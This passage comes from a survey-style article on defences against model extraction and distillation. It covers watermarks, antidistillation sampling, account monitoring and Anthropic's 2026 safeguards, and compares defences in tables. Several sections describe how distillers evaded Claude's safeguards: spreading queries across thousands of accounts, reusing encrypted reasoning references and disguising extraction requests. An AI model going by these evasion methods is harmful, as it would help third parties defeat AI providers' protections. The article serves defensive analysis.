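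The five stated figures add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent almost 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot spread its traffic far more thinly. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 each, fewer than the 100 PRADA needs before it can test an account. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that many accounts belong to one organisation, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and acts against the organisation as a whole.

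Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February account with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, because Anthropic has not published the logs.

The US government has made similar accusations. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation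 the core of these companies' development strategy.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. At most, they could have contributed to later versions. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what and when, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

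China rejects the allegations. It also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek had already disputed the claim that it built R1 on other companies' outputs.

### Watermarks that a student learns from text

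The owner of a language model can mark its answers, hoping that a student will pick up the mark. Ordinary text watermarks, which help people recognise machine-written text, are not designed for this, and *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) considers them ineffective once a student has trained on the text. Some earlier schemes for catching copies replace chosen words with synonyms so that the student learns the same unusual word choices, but a thief can edit out fixed substitutions. Another scheme, GINSEW, adds a faint wave pattern to the token probabilities. To detect it, the owner needs the suspect model's probabilities, which its operator may not provide.

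ModelShield lets the model choose the watermark words. The server adds an instruction to each customer's request, telling the model to include some special words as watermarks and to give this instruction priority over the request. If a customer asks for an email requesting a pay rise, the model writes the email and includes the words it has chosen. This is a plug-in defence because the owner doesn't need to train anything or have access to the probabilities. The only extra work is processing a slightly longer prompt.

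To test a suspect model, the owner looks up which queries the suspect's operator sent to the original model, collects answers from the suspect, and scores them for the watermark words. The owner then runs a statistical test on the 1% of answers with the highest scores. If the p-value is below 0.05, Pang and colleagues conclude that the suspect is a copy.

Pang and colleagues used ChatGPT as the teacher and three open models, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 and Mistral, as students. Their test could detect the watermark in students trained on as few as 400 answers, and the watermark harmed text quality about 29% less than existing methods did. They also report that the watermark survived when the thief edited the answers or diluted them with unmarked text.

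A threshold of 0.05 is very lenient for an accusation of theft. An owner who tested 20 innocent competitors would expect to accuse one of them, whereas DAWN was designed to make false accusations extremely rare. The test also requires the owner to know which queries the suspect's operator sent, which is hard to establish when the operator used thousands of accounts under false names or bought transcripts from someone else. An innocent developer's model could also pick up the mark if it was trained on web pages where customers had posted marked answers.

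Real campaigns may also remove such marks unintentionally. According to Anthropic, Zhipu passed harvested reasoning back through Claude to clean it before training, and Xiaomi used Claude to turn long conversations into tidier ones. A complete rewrite by a model not told to add watermark words would probably drop most of them. It would test a watermark more harshly than light editing, because it can change every sentence while keeping the content.

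### Antidistillation sampling

The owner can also choose words that make the text worse for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this while the teacher writes its reasoning. Like Prediction Poisoning, the method aims to turn the thief's gradient in a harmful direction. But a language model's customers don't see the probabilities, so it changes which token the server draws.

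The owner does not know which student model the thief will train, so they use a smaller "proxy" model with weights $\theta_P$ in its place. The owner also picks a skill to protect, such as solving maths problems, and measures the proxy's loss $\ell(\theta_P)$ on examples of it. Ideally, the server would train the proxy for one step on each possible next token and measure how much $\ell$ rises, but this would be far too slow with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

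Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small training step, the rise in loss is proportional to an inner product of two gradients:

$$\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P) \big\rangle$$

The same inner product also measures how much more likely the token becomes when the proxy's weights move slightly in the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$, which makes the proxy worse at the skill. The owner can therefore compute $g$ once, store a slightly damaged copy of the proxy, and compare the two copies:

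$$\hat{\Delta}(x_{t+1}) = \frac{\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number, 0.0001 in the experiments. One run of each copy scores every token in the vocabulary. Tokens that the damaged copy prefers are harmful to train on, so the server makes them more likely:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\, \theta_T) + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(\cdot)\right)$$

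Here $\theta_T$ are the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger $\lambda$ harms the student more but also makes the text worse.

Suppose the teacher, at temperature 1, would continue with "so" 60% of the time, "then" 30% and "hence" 10%, and $\lambda \hat{\Delta}$ is −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for these words. The server multiplies the probabilities by $e^{-0.5}$, $e^{0.5}$ and 1, then rescales them to 38%, 52% and 10%. The reader is now more likely to see "then" than "so", but either word is reasonable, and many such changes accumulate over a long answer.

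Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a teacher with 7 billion parameters. The proxy and the student had 3 billion each and came from different model families. With this method, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while producing reasoning that left the student worse than if it had not trained on it. When they instead raised the temperature, which makes the teacher's word choices more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before its reasoning did as much damage.

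The owner doesn't have to retrain the teacher, but needs examples of the skill and a suitable proxy. Each token takes two extra runs of the proxy. In these experiments, those runs took almost as much computation as running the teacher, although the proportion would be much smaller for a very large teacher.

### Keeping the altered reasoning readable

A teacher model can reach the right answer even when its reasoning is poorly written. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows antidistillation sampling switching into another language partway through an English maths problem and producing meaningless fragments. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found ungrammatical text and loops of repeated tokens in the same method's output, and reports that another defence, Defensive Output Generation, produces text that abruptly changes the subject or repeats the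 same point in different words. Measuring accuracy alone therefore understates what customers lose. A thief can also tell from such text that the owner is using a defence.

Both papers propose alterations that are harder to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* draws on research into "thought anchors", the sentences in a chain of reasoning that most influence what follows. An earlier method, PART, rewrites the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished, so it can't reduce the accuracy of the answers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that PART worked on students with up to 32 billion parameters.

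Reasoning that is correct and clear enough for a person to follow still contains the steps a student model needs, so all of these methods have to exploit some difference between how people read and how models train. However, a thief can change how the student model trains.

### What happens when the thief keeps training

These defences are usually tested right after the student has trained on the teacher's text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a serious competitor would go on to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In the paper's experiments, students trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning did better than students trained with only one of them.

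The two kinds of training complement each other. Distillation spreads a student's probability over many possible solutions, so it often finds a correct one if it can try repeatedly, and reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the solutions that work. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

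$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 16$, this is 56%. A poisoned student that gets only one attempt in 20 right looks useless on an ordinary test, but it still gives reinforcement learning plenty of correct attempts to build on.

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Right after distillation, students trained on the altered reasoning were clearly worse than one trained on unaltered reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost matched it and did better than a model that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher was so inaccurate that students could learn little from it. Even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be unacceptable in a commercial product.

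This is strong evidence against antidistillation sampling for maths, but the student in this test had only half a billion parameters, and the problems had answers that a program could check. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to legal advice or essays, so poisoned text might do more lasting damage there. Javaheri and colleagues also didn't test PART or the two methods from 2026.

### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

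Anthropic, OpenAI and Google protect their models' reasoning by showing customers only a summary of it, followed by the full answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* points out that a summary can introduce errors or leave out important steps, which may mislead a user who wants to check the model's work.

Summaries also protect less than they seem to. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to approximate the hidden reasoning from the summaries and answers, then trained student models on these reconstructions. They tested this with an open teacher, whose full reasoning was available for comparison. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions improved about as much as those trained on the original reasoning. The approach also worked on commercial models from all three companies, which agreed to publication of the results. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the hidden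 text as long as it is equally useful for training.

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it lets a thief reconstruct the model's reasoning even roughly. Owners could leave more steps out of the answers, but a researcher who asks for a proof needs those steps too.

A thief may also obtain the hidden reasoning itself. In a long conversation, the model needs access to its earlier reasoning, so Claude's interface gives the customer an encrypted reference that the server uses to look up the original text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek carried these references into new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning. Other campaigns disguised their requests for the reasoning. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

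OpenAI tested its safeguards with automated attackers that adapted to them and tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier exchange. It reports that the attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. The test measured recovery of the exact reasoning, so it does not cover reconstruction from summaries.

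### Anthropic's October 2026 measures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups the methods into three kinds.

The first restricts moving reasoning between accounts, which should prevent encrypted references from being reused elsewhere. A related safeguard, introduced with the Claude Fable 5.1 model, stops new accounts on the developer interface from editing the messages, tools or instructions that come before a piece of hidden reasoning. It was added because attackers had often made such edits to get Claude to reveal that reasoning.

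Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Such systems usually run a lightweight check on all traffic and a more careful one on whatever the first one flags, which reduces both computation and false alarms.

Finally, persistent abusers face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and the French technology site Clubic reports that some bans came less than two hours after a campaign began. Bans alone had not been enough, because when Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Charging for blocked queries makes trial and error expensive, somewhat like the puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed, but the charge applies only to requests that the classifier rejects.

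Anthropic measured the 90% to 99% fall itself and calls it early evidence. The figure refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The figure does not cover ordinary answers, or the use of Claude to grade and clean training data, as in the Zhipu campaign. It presumably also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to notice.

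Even a 99% fall may leave a thief with enough data. If it applied equally to a campaign of 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would remain. A 90% fall would leave 15 million, close to the February total. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* cites earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on only tens of thousands of reasoning traces outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. Copying a 2026 model's skills in coding and long tasks probably takes much more data than that. Still, the thief's benefit is unlikely to shrink in proportion to the number of tokens, because a thief who can get only a few will choose the most useful ones.

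The classifier's stated false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but this does not measure how many extraction attempts get through. If the rate applies to individual requests and errors occur independently, a customer's software agent that sends 200 requests during one job could have up to an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The errors probably cluster, so most developers would see none while a few with unusual workloads would see many.

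The protections also burden honest developers in other ways. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked queries even when Claude produces no answer, including legitimate queries that the filter rejects by mistake. Several developers also had to rewrite their software to comply with the new limits on conversations and reasoning. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Clubic adds that it does not know how long the protections will hold against new techniques.

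Strong safeguards on one model can push thieves towards another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, which has stricter cybersecurity safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's leading model because Zhipu's staff considered them less protected. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers share information about copying campaigns.

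The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would notice being blocked, but could be misled by an altered answer without knowing it. The advisory notes that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Alterations subtle enough to pass those checks might do little harm to a student model that is later trained with reinforcement learning.

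### Resold transcripts and ordinary distillation

Controls on extraction are designed for thieves who send the queries themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime instead bought transcripts from data vendors. Proxy services often save their users' conversations with Claude without the users' knowledge and sell them. These users want the answers for their own work, so a classifier that looks for extraction attempts finds nothing suspicious in their requests. Tom's Hardware considers this trade a main reason why companies may never be able to stop distillation entirely.

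Hiding the reasoning still helps here, because the reseller receives only the summary and the answer. But Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that these may be enough for a competitor with a good reinforcement-learning set-up. A text watermark would stay in a transcript however often it was resold, although ModelShield's test would have to work without the query history. Anthropic can also limit the supply of transcripts by requiring identity checks and closing the resellers' accounts.

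Distillation is also an ordinary and lawful technique. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI has offered distillation as a paid service. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes most distillation as fairly harmless data processing, in which a model refines text the developer already has. A start-up that uses a paid language model to clean its own dataset sends much the same requests as a company preparing data for a rival model, and the two may differ only in who the customer is and what the contract allows.

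In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the law firm Fenwick thinks unauthorised distillation probably breaches the provider's terms of service, but considers it unsettled whether the available remedies would protect the owner. Critics point out that US developers trained their models on pirated books and scraped articles. US companies may also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

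Commentators disagree about how far governments should go. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the copies, and that broader policies may be necessary. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that careless language could make a common research method look like a crime.

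The size of that contribution remains uncertain. According to Interconnects, the benefits will probably be uneven, with larger gains in areas where a company has no training pipeline of its own. Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues also suggest uneven benefits for small models. Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, but distillation made later training more effective. The number of exchanges in a campaign is therefore a poor guide to how much of the finished model's ability came from the teacher.

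## Comparing the defences on cost, security and data

Most owners can rule out many of these defences without looking at test results, because they lack the server, the training data or the time for another training run. The table below has one row for each family of defences, and the last column lists the hardest attack researchers have tried on any member of that family.

| Family | Where it runs | Attacker it addresses | Retraining | Data needed | Cost per query | Harm to honest users | Strongest attack tested |
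|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained watermarks | In the weights | Anyone whose copy the owner can query | Yes | Labelled training set | None | Up to about 3 points of accuracy | Informed removal, which cut one mark from 49% to 6% |
| Fingerprints | Owner's computer, after a theft | Mainly a thief with the file | No | Some images, or the private training set | None | None | Fine-tuning, pruning and extraction |
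| Watermarks in the answers | Server | Customer who trains a copy | None, or the last layer | None to about 5,000 images | A hash or a comparison of features | Some wrong or distorted answers | Learning to undo the mark, which cut it from 65% to 12% |
| Output perturbation | Server | Customer who trains a copy | Depends on the method | None to the labelled training set | From a lookup to three networks | Distorted confidence, sometimes 1 to 5 points of accuracy | Recovering the original answers |
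| Account monitoring | Server | Customer with unusual queries | No | Honest traffic or training images | Under 5 ms for D-ADD | False alarms | Padding with honest-looking images, or using many accounts |
| Puzzles | Server and customer's computer | Customer with revealing queries | Only for extra "teacher" models | Labelled training set | All the teachers, plus the puzzle | Up to 23% longer waits | Images from the model's own domain, which the puzzles barely slowed |
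| Encrypted or altered weights | Device, usually at loading | Thief with the file | No | None to 300 labelled images | None, or decrypting every weight | None | Repeating the owner's procedure, which restored 62% accuracy |
| Locks trained into the model | Device or server | Anyone without the credential | Yes | Labelled training set | From adding a pattern to redrawing the image | Little, or 16 to 38 points with smoothing | Searching for a working trigger |
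| Plug-in locks that check each image | Device or server | Outsider who can only query | No | None to 100 similar images, more for some models | About 1 ms for LymphNode | Every image needs a mark or patch | Forgery from 500 intercepted pairs, and fine-tuning |
| Secure enclaves | Protected hardware | Operator who reads the memory | No | None | Under 7% for most queries in one benchmark | None | Physical access, which exposed the keys |
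| Inversion defences in training | In the weights | Someone reconstructing training data | Yes | Labelled private data | None | Usually up to 10 points of accuracy | Gradient attack with adjusted settings |
| Altered or hidden reasoning | Language-model server | Customer who distils the model | No | None, or examples of the skill to protect | A summary, or two small-model runs per token | Missing or garbled steps | Further training by reinforcement learning |

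A paying customer with suitable images can get past more of these types of defence than any other attacker. Monitoring and puzzles rely on detecting unusual queries, locks accept any valid credential, and an enclave returns the same answers as an unprotected model. For a classifier, only watermarks and output perturbation affect the copy that customer makes.

### Why published comparison tables disagree

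Pei and colleagues rate LymphNode and five other locks on whether they need the original data or retraining, whether an owner can add them afterwards, and how much overhead they cause. In the HoneypotNet paper, Wang and colleagues compare five kinds of defence on overhead and on whether they log queries, hinder extraction, prove ownership or attack the copy.

Both tables have an "overhead" column, but the word covers different kinds of work. Pei and colleagues put retraining in a separate column, so they rate ModelLock's overhead "low" even though the owner has to fine-tune the model on thousands of redrawn images. Wang and colleagues rate watermarking "high", which must refer to training, since a trained watermark adds no work to a query. They also rate output perturbation "high", because it does extra work on every query.

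Wang and colleagues also group defences too broadly. They give Prediction Poisoning, Adaptive Misinformation and ModelGuard a single rating, although ModelGuard-S adds very little time. They say that watermarking has to be part of training, which isn't true of DAWN. They rate puzzles as "low", although the server has to run dozens of extra models on every query.

Each team's table uses columns that favour its own method. LymphNode gets the best mark in all four columns of its table, and HoneypotNet is the only entry in its table that can counterattack. Neither table shows how much protection remains against an informed attacker.

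Estimates of what an owner needs to prove a theft with DAWN differ because they assume different success rates for its watermark. Xu and colleagues calculate that proving theft of a bird classifier would take 6.7 million queries, whereas DAWN's designers needed 27 triggers for a model with 256 classes. The larger figure assumes that a smoothing attack has cut the mark's success rate to 0.24%. With 200 classes, chance alone could explain a rate that low, so the owner would have no case however many queries they sent. The smaller figure assumes that the copy still gives at least half of the planted answers.

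### What LymphNode's milliseconds add up to

The table converts three sets of timings published by Pei and colleagues into the extra computing time for a billion queries. The batch figures come from the number of images processed per second.

| Test | Undefended | Defended | Added per image | Added per billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LymphNode on ResNet-18, one image at a time | 1.70 ms | 2.74 ms | 1.04 ms | 289 hours |
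| LymphNode on ResNet-18, batches of 128 | 0.145 ms | 0.170 ms | 0.025 ms | 7 hours |
| LymphNode on ViT-Tiny, one image at a time | 1.54 ms | 2.60 ms | 1.06 ms | 294 hours |
| LymphNode on ViT-Tiny, batches of 128 | 0.058 ms | 0.062 ms | 0.004 ms | 1.2 hours |
| LymphNode on a face classifier | 0.082 ms | 0.088 ms | 0.006 ms | 1.7 hours |
| Categorical Inference Poisoning on the same classifier | 0.082 ms | 0.110 ms | 0.028 ms | 8 hours |
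| Prediction Poisoning on the same classifier | 0.082 ms | 0.308 ms | 0.226 ms | 63 hours |

On the same classifier, LymphNode adds less than 3% as much time as Prediction Poisoning. Comparing LymphNode's time in the first row with Prediction Poisoning's in the last would wrongly suggest that LymphNode adds more than four times as much.

Batching probably explains most of the gap between 289 hours and 1.7 hours. The plug-in adds less than 0.01% to the arithmetic, so most of the extra millisecond is likely the fixed time a graphics chip needs to start each small operation. This startup time is about the same for one image as for 128, so batching spreads it across the images. Pei and colleagues do not state the batch size or hardware for the face classifier.

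The relative delay also depends on the size of the model. A millisecond is 61% of the time ResNet-18 takes to process a tiny CIFAR10 image, but it would be 2% for a model that takes 50 ms. Different hardware could raise or lower these percentages, and none of the published timings come from the kind of small chip in a camera or scanner. Memory may also be tighter on such chips, and the plug-in raised ResNet-18's peak memory use from 93 to 109 MB.

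These timings also leave out the time users spend marking images, because the test images were already marked. Pei and colleagues report that creating 1,000 credentials takes less than two seconds. At that rate, just under 2 ms per image, marking a billion images would take up to 556 hours, longer than the lock itself takes. Making the marks survive JPEG compression takes far longer.

The figure for Prediction Poisoning looks too low. The published method computes a gradient for every class, and each gradient usually takes longer to compute than one run of the network. But the measured extra time is less than three runs of the face classifier would take. Pei and colleagues presumably used a simplified version or a much smaller stand-in network, so the original method could take well over 63 hours.

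A fair comparison would run every defence on the same model and chip, with the same image size, numerical precision and batch size. It would report the delay for a single image and the number of images processed per second, because delay matters to a scanner operator, while a cloud service's costs depend mostly on throughput. It would also report the owner's set-up time and the user's marking time separately.

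### What attack tests leave unstated

Security figures are even harder to compare than timings, because researchers test against very different attackers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* sorts 47 papers on copying image classifiers into 24 categories, based on what images the attacker has, how detailed the victim model's outputs are, and whether the attacker knows the model's architecture. No category contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter of the categories contain none.

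Most experiments allow 10,000 to 50,000 queries, while attacks with artificial images often need more than 100 queries for every image in the victim's training set. Real limits can be much lower. The paper cites a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most deployed models, and some models allowed fewer than 100 queries. However, unlimited access was the second most common answer.

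Pei and colleagues found that a thief's copy reached 42.9% accuracy with 1,000 queries to an undefended model, and 45.7% with 50,000 queries to a model protected by Prediction Poisoning. A limit of 1,000 queries would therefore have worked about as well as Prediction Poisoning, provided that the thief could not open more accounts.

The kind of images a thief has matters as much as the number. Researchers do not agree on basic terms, and some classify half of the victim's dataset as original data while others classify it as related data. Thieves with related images are the least studied group, although *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* suggests that they may be the most realistic for image classifiers. D-ADD and the puzzles also handle these thieves worst, so the published averages probably overstate how well both defences work.

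Starting from public pre-trained weights is another hidden advantage for a surrogate, because those weights already encode a lot about images. The advantage is greater if the victim started from the same weights. Only 18 of the 47 papers state how the surrogate was initialised, and seven state this for the victim. Pei and colleagues do not give the surrogate's starting weights, its architecture or the images that the thief sent.

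Such choices change the result even without a defence. KnockoffNets surrogates of undefended bird classifiers reached 54.8% accuracy in the tests by Atli and colleagues, 61.3% in the HoneypotNet paper, 68.0% in the original KnockoffNets paper and 71.3% in the ModelGuard paper. A defence that leaves the surrogate at 50% would lower accuracy by about 5 points from the lowest of these baselines and 21 from the highest. It is therefore better to compare each result with the undefended baseline from the same paper.

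*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* also argues that attacks which assume a well-informed thief are the most useful for testing defences, because they show the worst case. Of the 47 papers it reviews, 45 use CIFAR10 or one of two sets of small greyscale images, which shows a bias towards easy tasks. It cites evidence that copying only some of a model's classes takes fewer queries than copying all of them. An average over all classes could hide the theft of the few that a competitor wants.

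Researchers have begun to compare language-model defences under the same conditions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests ten defences against six attacks and two adaptive attacks, using the same models, query data and budgets. Each defence's effectiveness varies with the attack, and the ranking of the attacks depends on the metric. Weakening the signals that reveal a copy's origin can also make the copy less capable, so a thief who removes a watermark may be left with a worse model.

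### Which defences conflict

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes defences that prevent extraction as complementary to those that detect or prove it. An owner might reasonably want one of each, along with protection for private data, but defences that work well alone can interfere with each other.

Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 models to test this in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. They combined three ways of proving ownership with differentially private training and with adversarial training, which makes a model resist small malicious changes to its inputs. One of the ownership methods, radioactive data, marks a dataset with faint changes to some of its images.

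| Ownership method | With private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-set watermark | Success rate falls from 97–99% to 12–36% | Mark survives, but robust accuracy falls by 7 to 18 points |
| Radioactive data | Weaker but still detectable | Mark disappears |
| Dataset inference | No conflict | No conflict |

Trigger-set watermarking conflicts with private training because it needs the network to memorise 100 strange images, while private training limits the influence of each image. Szyller and Asokan found no setting that preserved both. They could restore most of the watermark by training on the trigger images without the privacy protection, but they question whether the resulting model still counts as private.

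Dataset inference avoids these conflicts but has a worse problem. Szyller and Asokan found that it can wrongly identify an independently trained model as stolen if the training data are similar, even when the two training sets share no images. They advise against using it unless the owner is sure that the training data are unique.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a quick rule for predicting whether two defences conflict, which avoids testing every pair. Defences applied at different stages conflict when the earlier one exploits a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a trigger-set watermark exploits backdoors, which adversarial training suppresses. Two defences applied at the same stage conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset and so overwrites the first. The rule correctly predicted seven of eight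 published results and had a balanced accuracy of 86% on 30 new combinations, which were tested on small networks for clothing and face images.

Plug-ins have the advantage that an owner can add them without changing the trained weights. When Duddu and colleagues combined DAWN with adversarial training on clothing images, surrogate models still reproduced every planted answer. Robust accuracy was 80% with the watermark and 77% without it.

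They did not test output perturbation, monitoring or locks, but their reasoning suggests that an owner who wants both ModelGuard-S and DAWN should apply DAWN last. ModelGuard-S replaces many answers with stored ones and could erase an earlier watermark, while DAWN changes only a few answers.

The rule covers only cases where a later defence undermines an earlier one, so it may miss conflicts in the other direction. For example, LymphNode and HoneypotNet both exploit a network's sensitivity to small adversarial changes, which adversarial training reduces. LymphNode might therefore need a stronger perturbation to disable a model that has already been adversarially trained.

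### A hospital device

Suppose a company sells a model that analyses medical scans and runs on a hospital's own hardware. The company cannot see the queries, so it cannot use account monitoring or puzzles. Defences that return wrong labels on purpose, such as DAWN and Neural Honeytrace, are unacceptable for diagnosis. ModelLock would redraw every scan with an image generator and might alter details that matter for the diagnosis. Authority Backdoor with smoothing loses too much accuracy, and homomorphic encryption is too slow.

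Theft of the model file is the most serious threat that the company can still address. Encrypting or altering the weights would help, with an enclave to protect the credential and the restored weights while the model runs. A hospital employee with physical access could still attack the hardware. Because the training data are patients' scans, the company should also consider an inversion defence during training, if it can tolerate the loss of accuracy.

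LymphNode would suit this device only if the runtime is trustworthy and the first layer does not use 8-bit arithmetic. Neither LymphNode nor an ordinary login would stop staff with valid credentials from copying the model. Returning only the top label would hinder them, but doctors may need the confidence scores.

### A paid image service

In a cloud service, the owner controls the server and can use almost any defence in the table. Locks are the main exception, because every paying customer would receive a credential. An enclave is useful only if the owner does not trust the hosting company.

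If customers need only a label, the service should return only a label. If they need confidence scores, ModelGuard-S is about as secure as returning labels alone. DAWN can be added to either if customers can tolerate a few wrong answers in every thousand. To enforce DAWN's watermark, the model's owner also needs a legal claim, such as a breach of the service's terms. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, current law protects models as trade secrets, and that protection ends after a leak.

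Whether monitoring is suitable depends on the task. D-ADD is a good choice for a narrow task such as recognising traffic signs, and its delay of under 5 ms per query would add at most 1,389 hours in total over a billion queries. It is unsuitable for a service that recognises everyday objects, because thieves and customers send much the same pictures. Prediction Poisoning is hard to justify for either task, since it adds more overhead per query than ModelGuard-S and fails against attacks that recover the original answers.

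### A language-model service

Most of the defences in the table do not apply to a service that returns text. ModelGuard and the noise matrix need a list of class probabilities to alter, D-ADD needs predicted classes, and the image locks need pixels to carry a credential. *JudgeStealer* (2026) finds few language-model defences that rely only on perturbing outputs and few dedicated query detectors, most of which adapt ideas developed for classifiers.

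Watermarks such as ModelShield's are easy to add but do not stop copying. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reports tests in which even detectors built to examine whole sessions became vulnerable when the thief split the queries across several sessions. The owner therefore has to link accounts that belong to the same organisation, as Anthropic does.

Antidistillation sampling reduces accuracy too much for a commercial service, and hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. That leaves account controls, usage caps and charges for blocked requests as the main ways to make copying expensive.

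### A finished model without its training data

An owner who has lost the training data, or is no longer allowed to use it, cannot add a trained watermark, an inversion defence or a lock that needs retraining. They also cannot use Adaptive Misinformation, early exits, MISLEADER, dataset inference or the puzzles. They can use D-ADD only if someone saved the class statistics while the data was still available.

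On a server, the owner can still use ModelGuard-S, and DAWN works without data if it hashes the exact image, though near-duplicate queries can then expose the watermark. HoneypotNet needs only images the owner can find online, and IPGuard can fingerprint the model without changing it.

If the model runs on a device, the owner can still use Deep-Lock, AdaLoc, AdvParams, LymphNode or the random-detector lock, which need at most a few hundred similar images. The owner still needs some labelled test images to check whether the lock disables the model for outsiders and whether it makes the model worse for authorised users.
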